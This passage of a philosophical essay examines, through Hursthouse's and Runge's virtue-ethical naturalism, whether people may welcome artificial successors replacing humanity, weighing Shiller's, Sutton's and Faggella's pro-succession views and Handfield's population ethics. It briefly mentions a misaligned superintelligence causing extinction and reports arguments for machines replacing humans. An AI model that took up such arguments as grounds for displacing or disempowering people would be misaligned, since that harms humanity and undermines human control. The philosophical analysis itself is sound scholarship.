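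Some defenders will accept the result. A family that values its farm may keep it at a small loss without being willing to lose everything on it. The objection has less force against Hursthouse, who does not rank futures by their total value. She would ask what a compassionate person would do for people whose lives were miserable, and that person might well decide not to bring more people into lives like that.

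Frick's view also leaves it uncertain whether a successor could carry on humanity's value. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what humanity is and why we value it, notes that Frick asks what humanity's survival amounts to but gives no positive answer. The paper suggests that most people think of humanity as something like a corporate body that is independent of its members, rather than simply as all the human beings now alive. A company can replace all its staff and remain the same company. Someone who thought of humanity like this might say that machines had joined it and then kept it going. Scheffler's chain of human generations is harder to extend to machines, because they would not be the next human generation.

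A better answer is that we have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist. G. A. Cohen, whom Mogensen mentions alongside Frick, argued that if we value a thing, we have a reason to keep it even if we could exchange it for something somewhat more valuable. Parents do not regret that they cannot swap their child for a more gifted one. If humanity is valuable in this way, we would not be justified in letting successors replace it merely because they were cleverer or happier. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) discusses what philosophers who disagree about how bad extinction would be should say if a misaligned superintelligence causes it. Cohen's argument would apply even if the machines were benign.

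Hursthouse could include this reason among the others. People do cherish things because they are worth keeping, and a settled disposition to cherish humanity in this way might be a virtue, or part of one. It could then be assessed by the four ends, as honesty is. A thousand years ago, when nobody could have ended the species, the disposition would probably have made little difference to people's lives. It could make a great difference in a population that was able to end itself, or to let something else take its place, and had no other strong reason not to. If the disposition passed the test, good people would sometimes act for the sake of humanity's survival, as they sometimes act for the sake of a promise. Humanity's survival would then be both a standard for judging character and an aim of good people, as hitting the target is both standard and aim for the archer.

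## Runge's argument that people must look to the species' long-term survival

Frick and Scheffler add a claim about humanity's value to explain why people have reason to preserve it. The philosopher Richard Friedrich Runge argued in 2024 that the naturalism of Hursthouse, Foot and Thompson needs no such addition. He thinks anyone who judges living things by the life form of their kind must already judge people partly by whether their ways of thinking and living are compatible with the species' long-term survival. In his summary on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work, he writes that a valid description of a life form must satisfy "a formal requirement of internal sustainability".

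Runge calls his position virtue-ethical longtermism. William MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time. Most of its defenders are consequentialists, and virtue ethics looks like a poor fit for it. Michael Slote, for example, holds that an empathetic person cares more about miners trapped underground today than about a larger number whom better safety equipment would save later. Runge thinks that adding a new virtue of foresight would be ad hoc, and that stretching existing virtues, such as benevolence, to cover distant generations would give up what makes virtue ethics attractive. He starts instead with what it takes to describe a kind of living thing.

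### Swans that lay one egg

The natural-historical judgments about a species together describe a complete life, and that description has to include reproduction. Frogs hatch in water as tadpoles, grow legs, leave the pond, eat insects and lay eggs. Most tadpoles die young, but the description is still true because it describes the lives that run their full course.

Suppose someone proposes that mute swans bond for life and each pair hatches a single egg. The population would then halve every generation, and a million swans would dwindle to one in about twenty generations. Runge concludes that this statement cannot belong to a valid description of swans. It violates what he calls the sustainability requirement, that statements about how members of a kind normally survive and reproduce must not together imply the kind's extinction.

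Whether a description meets the requirement also depends on the animal's surroundings. If a frog's egg has one chance in a thousand of becoming an adult, a female would need to lay about two thousand eggs for two to survive, so a description on which frogs lay two eggs in a lifetime fails. A valid description therefore mentions both the predators in the pond and the thousands of eggs.

So far, Runge has added little to the description reading of the second end, because few naturalists would deny that a description of swans should explain why there are still swans.

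### The cats of Stephens Island

A description of a species must include its normal dangers, but not every misfortune. Foot imagines a trap that happens to catch the fastest deer in a forest, and the deer is unlucky but still a good deer. Runge adds that even if small meteorites struck the forest every year and occasionally killed a deer, deer would not need a defence against meteorites. Which dangers count depends on the kind of animal. Wolves belong to the habitat of deer, so a deer too slow to escape them is defective, but an earthworm that a wolf treads on has only had bad luck.

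Runge's main example is the Stephens Island wren, a small flightless bird. By the nineteenth century it survived only on one island of less than a square mile off New Zealand. If a single infertile cat had reached the island and killed every wren, Runge would call the extinction an accident. The description of the wren would stay the same, and the dead birds would have been good wrens.

If cats establish a breeding population, however, meeting a cat becomes normal. We would then have to describe wrens as escaping their enemies by running about at night, while living among hunters that run faster and see well in the dark. Birds that lived like this would die out, so the description is invalid and no longer sets a standard, and we have to look for another. If a few wrens could still develop the ability to fly, which had been a waste of energy before the cats came, flight might become part of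 what makes a good wren.

Foot accepted that standards can change in this way. In an interview published in Voorhoeve's *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), she remarks that city foxes need less speed because they can get food without it. But she warns against narrowing the conditions too far. A predator's lack of fierceness may be useful in a zoo but may still be a defect, because a zoo is not its natural habitat.

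It is harder to believe that the wrens lose their natural goodness when their description becomes invalid. A wren that sits on its eggs still seems a better wren than one that tramples them, even if the cats will eat both. Hursthouse would probably agree, since she allows that a good wolf may starve in a ruined forest. Runge largely removes the difficulty by adding that we revise the habitat to find out whether a new standard is emerging. If no wren could ever adapt, the revision would have no purpose, and presumably the old standard would still apply to the doomed birds.

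### Why reason does not lift the requirement

People can distance themselves from their inclinations, so perhaps they can also distance themselves from their species' survival. A society might agree to make its present members as happy as possible and leave nothing for later generations.

Runge replies that a person who steps back from her inclinations is still human. Even if she identified as one of the inhabitants of Saturn that Kant once speculated about, human standards would still apply to her. Reasoning is also part of how human beings keep their societies going. Bees defend their hive by stinging, but people have no such fixed response, so they have to work out what to do and need the courage to do it. A form of reasoning that leads people to let the species die out therefore cannot be the good human form, for much the same reason that laying one egg cannot be how swans live.

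Runge's argument doesn't answer the authority objection, because a person who asks why human standards should govern her already knows that she is human. He assumes the framework he shares with Foot and Hursthouse and works out what follows from it.

### From asteroids to the death of the Sun

If an asteroid had wiped out humanity a thousand or even a hundred years ago, Runge would have classed it with the infertile cat. He thinks the same event next year would be different, because we now know that large asteroids hit the Earth at long intervals and have caused mass extinctions, and we could in principle build devices to deflect them. Unlike deer, which belong in the forest, human beings have no particular habitat. They can live almost anywhere because they have reason and the virtues to deal with the dangers they find there. So the asteroid resembles the wolf that a vigilant deer should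 notice and escape, and a society that failed to respond would be dysfunctional, like a hive with no bees to defend it.

This is plausible if people have enough warning. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit by roughly half an hour, which shows that deflection can work on a small scale. But nobody could deflect a ten-kilometre asteroid discovered a few months before impact. Any fault would lie in earlier decisions not to search the sky or prepare, and many of the victims might have had no part in those decisions.

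Runge then extends the requirement to later generations. A description of birds may include how they feed and protect their chicks, but it leaves out the generations after that, which birds influence only through their chicks. Human beings, however, know that their species has a future and that they can influence it. Runge concludes that a description of the people alive now should include the fate of later generations. His most distant example is the Sun, which will become a red giant and destroy the Earth. Our societies can make it easier or harder for later people to leave the solar system before then.

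To illustrate this, Runge imagines rational beings under the surface of Mars. Most of them have an organ that signals when they have become grandparents, and they then lose control and try to kill their grandchildren, usually successfully. In a minority the organ does not work, so they attack only if they find out in some other way. The majority bear and rear children but would still die out, so he takes the minority as the standard for a good Martian. Since Martian families need to keep the news from the grandparents, dishonesty might be a virtue on Mars.

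Runge thinks it makes no difference if the Martians acquire the murderous trait after birth, or if they build robots to hunt down their descendants in the far future. He also sees no decisive difference between killing a later generation and knowingly leaving it without the resources to survive a foreseeable danger. Sparta could not last if Spartans either killed their children by hand or abandoned them in the wilderness.

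The Martian example better supports a duty not to cause extinction than a duty to prevent it. The swans also take many generations to die out, so the requirement already covered the distant future before Runge mentioned human knowledge. A way of life that causes the species to die out is unsustainable however long that takes. But the Sun will swell whatever we do, and a duty to prepare for that depends entirely on Runge's claim that our knowledge and influence make the distant future part of how we live.

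### Whether knowledge changes the life form

Runge compares human foresight to the bee's ability to see ultraviolet light. Bees use that light to find nectar, so it belongs to their habitat, and a bee that cannot see it or does not respond to it has a natural defect. Likewise, he thinks the ability to foresee distant dangers brings those dangers into the human habitat.

However, the bee's sight has a function in the bee's life, and Foot holds that a feature bears on goodness only if it has a function. Knowing about the Sun's distant future has no obvious function in anybody's life. Storing grain for the winter clearly has one, as does building a sea wall to protect one's grandchildren. But our ability to calculate what will happen in five billion years does not show that a good human life includes preparing for it, any more than our ability to count the grains of sand on a beach shows that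 we ought to count them.

A defender could say that the description of human beings has not changed. It always included reason, foresight and care for those who come after, and new knowledge has only given people more occasions to use them. This would fit Foot's remark to Voorhoeve that some standards shift as people change their surroundings, while every society needs courage, temperance and wisdom. It also avoids implying that we have a different life form from people in ancient Rome. But the duty to distant generations would then depend on what wisdom and justice require, so the defender would have to give up Runge's claim to have derived longtermism without reinterpreting the virtues.

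Foot herself thinks that practical reason can require people to look ahead whether or not they care about the future. She asks Voorhoeve about a young smoker who says he does not mind the chance of getting lung cancer in twenty years. She regards his indifference as a defect, and argues that it is hard to explain why without also counting a lack of charity or justice as one. This supports Runge against the view that people have reason to consider only what they already want. But the smoker is risking his own health, whereas the people of the distant future are not us. Extending the argument to them would require a further premise about what we owe to others or about the species.

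### The end of the universe

Physicists expect the universe to go on expanding and cooling until it can no longer support life. If humanity is certain to die out, it may seem that no description of human life can satisfy the sustainability requirement.

Runge answers that a future change counts as a normal threat only if people now have the potential to affect whether later generations can overcome it. We may have this potential with the Sun, but not with the Big Freeze. When a species has done everything it could to survive in the universe as it is, its end resembles an accident. A way of life meets the requirement if it does not itself end the species, even if it cannot last forever.

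This is a reasonable answer, since naturalists want standards that the creatures in question could meet. But it makes the extent of the duty depend on guesses about technology. Someone who thinks that people will never travel to other stars should put the death of the Sun in the same category as the Big Freeze, and Runge would need an argument about engineering to object. His case is much stronger for dangers of the next few centuries, such as wars and pandemics.

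### Minimal and humanist

Runge describes his longtermism as minimal and humanist. It is minimal because it asks only that the far future contain beings for whom things can go well or badly. There need not be many of them, and their pleasures need not outweigh their pains. A fairly small population living under hard conditions might be enough, if its members could still take responsibility and live virtuous lives. His view is humanist because it gives priority to the survival of humanity's descendants over that of other beings.

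Consequentialist longtermists usually argue by comparing expected numbers of lives. Suppose a charity can either save ten thousand people now or reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion. If the future would otherwise contain a hundred trillion people, the reduction is worth a hundred thousand lives on average, ten times as many as the charity could save today. Runge rejects this calculation because he thinks goodness is relative to a life form and so cannot be added up across lives and species.

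Runge also differs from consequentialists on why extinction would be bad. If humanity died out because people were greedy, a consequentialist would point to the happiness that future people would have had, while Runge would say that many people must have been vicious and their societies dysfunctional. He thinks it matters that we leave later generations able to survive because we can't live good and virtuous lives without doing so.

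His view therefore leaves room for generosity that does nothing for the long term. A compassionate person may give money to a homeless man she passes, though an effective charity could do more with it. Runge suspects that people who reduce everything to quantities tend to do harm even when they mean well, so a humanity with ordinary, present-focused empathy might also last longer. He thinks there is reason to believe this psychological and historical claim, but he doesn't present it as established. If calculating people turned out to be better at preventing disasters, his own requirement would count in their favour.

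Runge considers himself closer to Hans Jonas than to MacAskill. Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology has given people power over the whole human future, and that they must act so genuine human life can continue on Earth. Like Runge, he did not call for as many happy people as possible, but his reasoning was different. Jonas thought that nature contains purposes, that it is better for there to be purposes than not, and that human beings, who alone can take responsibility, must ensure that responsibility does not disappear from the world. His model of responsibility was the care of a newborn baby, whose mere existence obliges whoever can care for it to do so.

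This difference affects whether the arguments would extend to artificial beings that replaced humans, though neither philosopher draws that conclusion. If such beings could take responsibility for one another and for the living world, part of Jonas's reason for preserving humanity would apply to them too, but Runge's would not, because it depends on what a description of the human species must contain.

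### From a valid description to a good person

Runge's requirement determines which descriptions of a life form are valid. To conclude that someone is defective, he needs the further claim that a trait is a defect if no valid description could include it. The requirement applies to the statements in a description taken together. If it applied to each trait separately, a celibate nurse would count as defective, because a species in which everyone was celibate would have no next generation. But "some people have no children and others have enough" describes a species that can continue, much as a valid description of bees can include "the worker bee does not breed" if it also mentions the queen.

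People who hope for humanity's replacement can use the same defence. "Most people want humanity to continue, and a few hope that machines will take its place" also describes a species that can go on, as long as the few don't succeed. Runge could reply that the species would then survive only by luck. He rejects the description of the grandchild-killing Martians partly because their survival would depend on luck or individual failure.

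The strength of this reply depends on what those few can do. When nobody could end the species, a hermit who longed for its end was no danger to it. If a small group can build a weapon or a machine that kills everyone, the rest of humanity cannot make up for them by having more children, the way other families make up for the nurse. So the requirement clearly rules out a readiness to end humanity, even in very few people, once they have the means. It gives much less reason to object to a wistful attitude that never affects what anyone does.

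The requirement does not forbid a fall in the birth rate either, as long as people have more children again when they become scarce.

Hursthouse treats the continuance of the species as one of four ends and ranks none of them first, whereas Runge makes long-term survival a precondition for anything else that counts as good in a human being. A naturalist could apply a similar condition to the other ends, since people who all lived in unrelieved terror would hardly be living good human lives either. Without that addition, Runge's minimal longtermism leaves open how much enjoyment or individual safety people should give up for survival.

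### The person or her society

Runge applies the requirement to people's dispositions, their ways of reasoning and the societies that shape both. He says that reasoning from egoistic hedonism, the view that people should pursue their own pleasure, could lead them to let the species die out. Intemperance can too, by keeping people from acting on what they know. He also argues that modern capitalism, which he considers probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, weakens the virtues.

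These judgements can differ. A nurse may be just and kind in a country whose industries are making the planet uninhabitable. Runge says at one point that natural goodness belongs to human beings only if their societies too are compatible with long-term survival, which seems to deny that she can be a good person. In another paper, on sustainable consumption, he similarly describes being part of a sustainable form of life as a kind of condition for virtuous consumption to be possible, according to the paper's German abstract on PhilPeople. Yet he also allows that some members of a generation that caused extinction might have been virtuous, though they lived in dysfunctional societies.

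The second view is better, because no individual can make a society sustainable alone. The nurse could still be at fault if she never asked what her country was doing or refused any part in changing it. This resembles the collective reading of the demand to have children, on which people keep the species going together and in different ways. When Voorhoeve asks Foot why the species and not a society should set the standard, she says that there may be no strict boundary and that it does not matter much. For Runge it does matter, because one society can flourish for centuries by means that would eventually destroy the species.

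### Accepting a successor

Runge does not discuss whether people may accept a successor to humanity, but his definitions suggest an answer. Any successors for whom things could go well or badly would satisfy minimal longtermism without the humanist part, so on that view we could let humanity die out if conscious machines were certain to outlast it. The humanist part rules this out. Runge speaks of the descendants of the human species, which would include a daughter species but not machines, because his argument concerns how living things reproduce.

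The arrival of a successor also makes no difference to whether a description is sustainable. A description on which swans lay one egg in a lifetime would lead to their extinction even if geese moved onto every lake they left empty. Similarly, a settled policy of paying people not to have children until the last person dies would fail the requirement even if kind machines took over afterwards. Violent replacement fails more obviously, and the example of the Martians who build robots to kill their descendants is close to such a case.

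Someone who favours machine heirs might reply that "human beings build their successors and then give way to them" is a complete description of a species with a beginning and an end. Individual lives also end, and a salmon that dies after spawning is not defective. But the salmon's death completes its life because it has left young salmon behind. The last human generation would leave no children, so by Thompson's and Foot's account its members' lives would lack something that the description of any living kind includes. This gives a naturalist a reason to reject the proposal, but someone who does not think that belonging to a living kind settles how she should live need not accept it.

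Another of Runge's papers concerns whole brain emulation, which would copy the workings of a human brain in a computer in enough detail to reproduce its experiences. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, there would be a compelling case that a robot running such a copy has human-like moral status, and utilitarians and deontologists struggle to refute it. Runge thinks naturalistic virtue ethics gives more reason for scepticism. If he is right, replacing humanity with such emulations would not continue the human species in the relevant sense, even if the emulations remembered being human.

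His position on kinds is less settled than this suggests. In a separate 2024 paper, he urges naturalists to give up the idea that each species has a fixed essence and to accept local ethical supervenience, roughly the principle that two beings who are alike in themselves and in their situation must also be alike ethically. On that principle, a being made in a laboratory but physically just like us would have to meet the same standards as we do, whatever its ancestry. A machine with a different body and no parents or children would not be like us in this way, so the principle does little to show that our standards apply to the artificial heirs most people have in mind.

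Runge's answer about the end of the universe leaves room for one kind of successor. If human beings could no longer survive anywhere, whatever they did, making machines to outlast them would not cause the species to die out. The makers would not be giving up on humanity by hoping that the machines would flourish. But it would be hard to know that this point had been reached, because people who already preferred the machines might be too quick to believe it.

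## Whether impartial benevolence can justify preferring a successor

Runge argues that people may accept machines as humanity's successors only if human beings can no longer survive anywhere. Some philosophers and computer scientists think instead that if other beings would live better lives than ours, a person who cares equally about everyone should want them to take our place even while humanity is thriving. People can also welcome humanity's end out of despair or contempt, but this argument appeals to impartial benevolence, a motive that most of us admire.

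### Shiller's argument

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Derek Shiller argues that if we can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it. Many people already apply this principle to forests and public debt. He predicts that, in the not-too-distant future, we will plausibly be able to make artificially intelligent creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose, including traits that would give them better lives than human beings have. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to making these creatures.

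People could carry out the plan without killing anybody, presumably by having no more children, since Shiller wants it to require little sacrifice from us.

An invented example shows why the harm to the last human generation might look small. Suppose the Earth can support either eight billion people or eight billion artificial creatures, and that on some agreed scale a human life is worth 50 and an artificial one 80. Suppose also that childlessness, and the knowledge of being the last, reduce each life in the final human generation from 50 to 30. That generation's one-time loss is 160 billion, while each artificial generation that lives in place of a human one adds 240 billion.

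Someone who cares more about human beings than about other creatures might still refuse the exchange. Impartial benevolence removes that reason for refusing, because it is equal concern for the good of all beings, whatever their kind or their relation to oneself.

Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019), a critical blog post, replies that people did not need AI to start replacing themselves. Language and writing are artificial, since we have to learn them, unlike breathing, and they have already let humanity live better lives. This is true, but the first people who could write were the children of people who could not. Writing changed how human beings lived, whereas Shiller proposes that there should be no more human beings. The comparison would better support improving ourselves than replacing ourselves.

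Other advocates of succession appeal to more than benevolence. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable for four reasons: humanity has no unified point of view that would let it prevent succession, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. All four could be true even if the successors had miserable lives, or no experiences at all, so they give a benevolent person no reason to welcome the change. Sutton also said that we can choose to see such beings as our offspring and be proud of them. That is a reason to welcome them, but pride in one's own offspring is a partial attitude.

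Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, is closer to Shiller. He uses "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His phrase "morally valuable" leaves open whether the successor's own happiness is what matters.

### Whether making happy beings is a benefit

Shiller's conclusion requires both equal concern for everyone and the assumption that an outcome is better when happier beings come into existence instead of less happy ones, even though nobody who would have existed anyway is better off. Population ethicists, who evaluate outcomes in which different people exist, disagree about this assumption.

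Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, sorts theories about the value of populations into three groups. On optimistic theories, such as total utilitarianism, an additional life is valuable at least when it contains more good than bad. On pessimistic theories, a typical additional life makes things worse, and the most extreme of these theories imply that an empty population is best. Indifferent theories tend to imply that two populations made up of different people are equal in value or cannot be compared.

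Handfield's classification can be applied to Shiller's proposal, though Handfield does not do so. An optimist who expects the artificial creatures to have excellent lives should find the proposal attractive. A pessimist might agree that people should stop having children, but would see no reason to create the artificial creatures. On an indifferent theory, the successors' happiness gives us no reason to replace ourselves, and the losses of the last human generation count against doing so. A person could therefore care equally about everybody and still think Shiller wrong.

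As Handfield notes, indifferent theories tend to imply that we do nothing wrong if, on a whim, we bring about future lives much worse than the lives other people would have had. Many people find that unacceptable, and those who do will have difficulty dismissing Shiller's principle. So it is reasonable to grant Shiller an optimistic theory and ask whether the benevolence his argument calls for would be a virtue.

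### Hursthouse's doubt about impersonal benevolence

Hursthouse raises this question in chapter 10 of *On Virtue Ethics*, just after the fullest statement of her virtue criterion (p. 224). She wants to show that the four ends limit what we can call a virtue. Her example is "completely impersonal benevolence", her name for impartial benevolence, as the philosopher Peter Singer might conceive of it. Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, regardless of species.

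Hursthouse doubts that impartial benevolence would serve the continuance of the species or the good functioning of the social group. Human babies need years of care, and parents provide it largely because they love their own children more than other people's. A father up at night with a feverish baby does not compare her needs with those of every other child. If he did, he would nearly always find one who needed his time or money more. The social group likewise depends on people liking each other's company and standing by their friends.

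Hursthouse therefore asks the defenders of impersonal benevolence for "at least a speculation" about how rational animals who had come to "care naught for their own children or each other's company" could still be social animals that bring up their young. These animals would also have to give their children a moral education that made them impersonally benevolent too. Somebody has to teach a virtue to each generation, so a trait will not last if the people who have it lack the attachment that leads parents to teach it.

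Hursthouse tentatively places the onus on the other side. She does not claim to have proved that impersonal benevolence could never be a virtue, and a good enough speculation would meet her challenge. She is also criticising an extreme trait, "completely" impersonal benevolence, and a person can give generously to strangers without loving her own children any less.

Hursthouse's work on animals shows that she does not object to concern for other species as such. In *Applying Virtue Ethics to Our Treatment of the Other Animals* (2006), she reaches roughly the same practical conclusion as Singer about factory farming, though she argues from cruelty and greed. She disagrees with the way Singer and others rank beings by a few psychological capacities. Suppose her house is on fire and her cat is inside. By the usual rankings her life matters more than his, so she should leave him there. She thinks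 that running a high risk of death to save him would be "sentimental idiocy", but that if the risk is fairly low and her death would devastate no one, going back might well be a good decision, because he is her cat and she has taken responsibility for him.

The example counts against a ranking that automatically gives cleverer or happier machines a stronger claim than people. It also shows that when Hursthouse thinks about concern for other beings, she considers the particular animal, the danger and the relationship, rather than which of the two lives has more value.

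### Testing the preference for a successor

Hursthouse never applied her test to replacing humanity, so the verdicts here are inferences. Someone with no special love for anybody would fail the test for the reasons she gives. But a man who adores his two daughters and sees his friends every week could still think that if machines could live much better lives than people, humanity ought to let them take over after his grandchildren's time. Hursthouse's remarks about neglected children would not apply to him.

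His readiness to let humanity die out still works against the second end, the continuance of the species. Once people could build such machines, a population that shared his attitude would end the human species on purpose. His attitude therefore fails even the weaker wording of the criterion.

Tomas could not make up for this by serving the other ends well, because the ends work together, so he is no better placed than the idle wolf. Hursthouse's test also does not count the happiness of artificial creatures, since none of the four ends includes it. That happiness is the benefit Tomas cares about most, and Shiller's argument depends entirely on it.

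Tomas could instead appeal to compassion, which Hursthouse regards as a virtue and which extends beyond our own species. If conscious machines already existed and were suffering, compassion would give us reasons to help them, perhaps even if doing so required some sacrifice. It is much less clear that compassion gives us a reason to create them. A compassionate person responds to need, and creatures that do not exist have no needs. People care in advance about a child they are going to have, but they do not usually think they owe it to possible children to bring the happiest of them into the world. Tomas's wish for the world to contain better lives may be generous, but it is not the compassion that leads people to give up factory-farmed meat.

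Hursthouse also argues, in *Virtue Ethics and the Treatment of Animals*, that the theories of Singer and Tom Regan, a philosopher who defends animal rights, are unsatisfactory because each implicitly picks out a single virtue. She thinks we should consider all the virtues and vices that bear on a problem. Shiller's argument invites the same criticism, since it appeals to our wish to do good and to little else. We could also ask whether it is arrogant for one generation to settle the fate of the species, or whether it would be just to press people who want children to do without them.

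### Parents who believe in impartiality

A defender of impartial benevolence can say that Hursthouse describes it unfairly. People who try hard to do good for strangers often have happy families. Some couples give away a large part of their income and raise several children on the rest. A person who pays for bed nets against malaria also helps hundreds of other parents bring up their children, which seems to serve the continuance of the species well.

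Peter Railton gave this reply a theoretical basis in 1984. He imagines a man, Juan, whose wife works in another city. When she is feeling low, he buys a plane ticket to visit her, although the money could have helped dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Juan goes because he loves her. He also believes that the world is better when people have close relationships like theirs, and he would think again if it were not. On Railton's view, someone can judge ways of living by their overall results and, for that reason, not always calculate results.

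Singer's own conduct supports the point. When his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he and his sister spent a great deal on her care, and he told an interviewer that questions about such care were perhaps harder than he had thought, because it is different when it is your own mother. Critics called him a hypocrite, but Hursthouse would have more reason to say that he acted as a good son.

She can accept all these examples, because none of them shows completely impersonal benevolence. Juan has a special love for his wife and a concern for strangers, and Hursthouse can call both virtues. To meet her challenge, a critic would have to show that people could bring up children well without special love. One could imagine a village where all the adults love all the children equally. The nearest large experiment was on the Israeli kibbutzim, where for decades most children slept in communal houses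 and trained carers did much of the childcare. Parents still loved their own children in particular, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had brought the children home to sleep. The founders wanted equality rather than Singer's benevolence, so the experiment does not settle the matter, but it favours Hursthouse's side.

This reply helps Shiller more than it helps Singer. Tomas has already granted that parents should love their children, as Juan grants that he should love his wife. Tomas's beliefs about the distant future hardly affect how he brings up his daughters. Only the second end, by itself, could count against him, and we have seen how hard it is to show that it has authority over a person who does not accept it.

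### Gowans on concern for every human being

Christopher Gowans argued in 2008 that Foot's and Hursthouse's naturalism cannot support moral universalism, the widely accepted idea that each human being has moral worth and so deserves significant moral consideration. Both philosophers write as if virtuous people act by this idea. Their charitable person helps a stranger because he needs help, wherever he comes from. Gowans thinks that the naturalistic test, especially in Hursthouse's more elaborate version, justifies a restricted charity at best.

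A rich town illustrates the objection. Its people are honest and generous to one another but do nothing about a famine in the next country. They live long and enjoy themselves, they bring up their children with care, and their town runs smoothly. The human species is in no danger. Their indifference does not seem to damage any of the four ends, yet most of us think something is badly wrong with them. If the test cannot explain what is wrong, we may not want to rely on it to show that benevolence has gone too far.

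Settegast replies that Hursthouse never meant us to test beliefs directly against the ends. This is fair to her, but if we can't derive concern for strangers directly from the ends, we can't directly refute the belief that successors would be better than us from them either. We would have to ask what sort of character acts on that belief, and Tomas's character is mostly admirable.

Hursthouse has another answer in the weaker wording of her criterion. Universalism asks us to give every human being significant consideration, not to care about everyone equally. A mother can refuse to cheat strangers and send money for famine relief while still putting her own children first. Such concern is not inimical to any of the four ends, so it may count as a virtue. Other ethical beliefs, such as that a starving person's hunger is a reason to feed him, can then give us reason to think that the townspeople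 ought to have it. In her image of the ship at sea, those beliefs are also planks, and they are at least as sound as her claims about wolves.

This answer also lets Hursthouse treat Gowans's objection and the case for replacement differently. She can accept concern for distant strangers, which passes the weaker test, and reject a readiness to let humanity end, which fails it. But she has then admitted that some of our firmest convictions about whom to care for do not come from the four ends. An impartialist will say that those convictions, applied without exceptions, lead to equal concern for all beings.

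### Whether the test takes the answer for granted

Singer compares giving special weight to one's own species with giving special weight to one's own race or sex. Someone who accepts the comparison will not see it as an objection that impartial benevolence fails to serve the human species, because he denies that the species should have special weight. Hursthouse's test seems to assume from the start that he is mistaken.

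Hursthouse could reply that the impartialist, like her, starts from ethical beliefs he has not proved, such as that pain matters equally whoever feels it, and that we have to test these against everything else we believe. Most of us believe that people who love their children are better than those who do not. If complete impartiality conflicts with this belief, it has a problem that does not depend on any theory about species.

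That reply works well against an impartialist who wants to reform human life, but less well against an advocate of replacing human beings with machines. Hursthouse asks how a species of impersonally benevolent animals could go on rearing its young, but the advocate of replacement does not want the species to go on. He needs his attitude to last only until the final generation of human beings has handed over to the machines. The machines might need no parents, in which case impartial benevolence could even be a virtue in them, since the standards for a good member of a kind depend on how that kind lives.

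So the advocate of replacement clearly fails the test, but the test is unlikely to persuade him, because he agrees that his attitude would end the species and denies that this is a fault. In *Really Naturalizing Virtue*, Stephen Brown lists this kind of freedom as one of three problems for theories like Hursthouse's, since human beings, unlike other organisms, can set their own ends. Brown thinks a naturalist can answer all three. But to answer the advocate of replacement, a naturalist would have to show both that a rational animal still has a life form and that someone who makes it his end to create better beings is making a mistake.

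### Partial reasons and the last generations

Handfield asks what would be bad about humanity ending sooner, given that it must end at some time. His argument does not start from the human life form, and his conclusion does not fully support either side. He sees no value in the mere length of a species' life. He imagines one population the size of New York City's that lasts a short time and another the size of Swindon's that lasts far longer. He matches each life in the first with an equally good life in the second, and can find no reason to prefer the longer history.

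His main reason for carrying on is that people's projects need successors. A scientist, a gardener or a campaigner hopes that others will continue the work. He represents this with a simple model of the wellbeing of each generation *i* when there are *n* generations altogether:

*wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)*

Here *p* stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s* for shared goods, which it gets when later generations take part in its projects. The last generation loses the shared goods, so it has a strong reason not to be the last. Handfield calls such reasons partial because they are strongest for the people whose projects are at stake.

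Handfield then describes how the present generation's reasons for having descendants can conflict with impartial reasons. Suppose a generation has private goods worth 10 and would gain shared goods worth 4 if it had descendants, but those descendants would live in such harsh conditions that their own lives were worth −20. Having children would make the present generation better off but the world as a whole worse. Handfield thinks such a conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough, because neither the Sun nor the universe will support life forever. Cohen's reason for conserving what is already valuable would carry some weight at that point, but Handfield expects the impartial reasons to prevail. He adds that people's attachment to their own projects may blind them to this, and that it may take great moral courage to recognise that it is time for humanity to end.

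This gives Shiller less support than it might seem to, because a person could accept Handfield's impartial duty to end the species and reject Shiller's. Handfield's duty applies when all future human lives would be wretched, whereas Shiller's applies when human lives are good but other lives would be better.

Handfield's partial reasons, on the other hand, do not clearly favour human beings over artificial heirs. In a note he says that we would gain nothing if an unrelated species of aliens happened to produce the achievements we hope for from our descendants, because we need some connection with those who come after us. He thinks this connection has to be cultural and not biological, but he sets the difference aside by supposing that no other species will continue our culture. Machines that learned from us might continue it, and the last human generation could then have its shared goods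 without any human descendants.

John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, argues that making artificial offspring could give our own lives more meaning. Like Scheffler, he thinks much of the meaning in our lives depends on human-like lives continuing after we die, and he regards artificial offspring as a plausible and perhaps better way to secure this. Unlike Shiller, he bases his case on what successors would do for us rather than on how happy they would be.

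How far this reason applies depends on what people are attached to. A composer may be content to know that machines will play her music, but a machine that remembers the family's stories would not fulfil a father's hope for grandchildren. Attachments like his matter to Hursthouse's four ends because they are largely how human beings continue their species.

She could also accept most of what Handfield says about the very distant future. A couple who knew that any child of theirs would live in unrelieved misery would have a good reason not to have one, and they could see that reason by thinking about the child, without adding up the value of the world. Compassion and Handfield's impartial duty would then lead to the same choice. They would lead to different choices in Shiller's case, because the children people would otherwise have had would have lived good lives, and compassion gives no reason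 to prevent such lives.

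## Whether welcoming humanity's replacement is a defect of the will

Tomas adores his daughters and hopes that happier beings will replace people after his grandchildren have died. His hope fails Hursthouse's test because it works against the continuance of the species. But an attitude can fall outside the virtues without showing a defect in the person's will. Other people welcome humanity's replacement out of contempt, despair or pride, so the same verdict probably doesn't apply to every case.

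### Roots, eyes and wills

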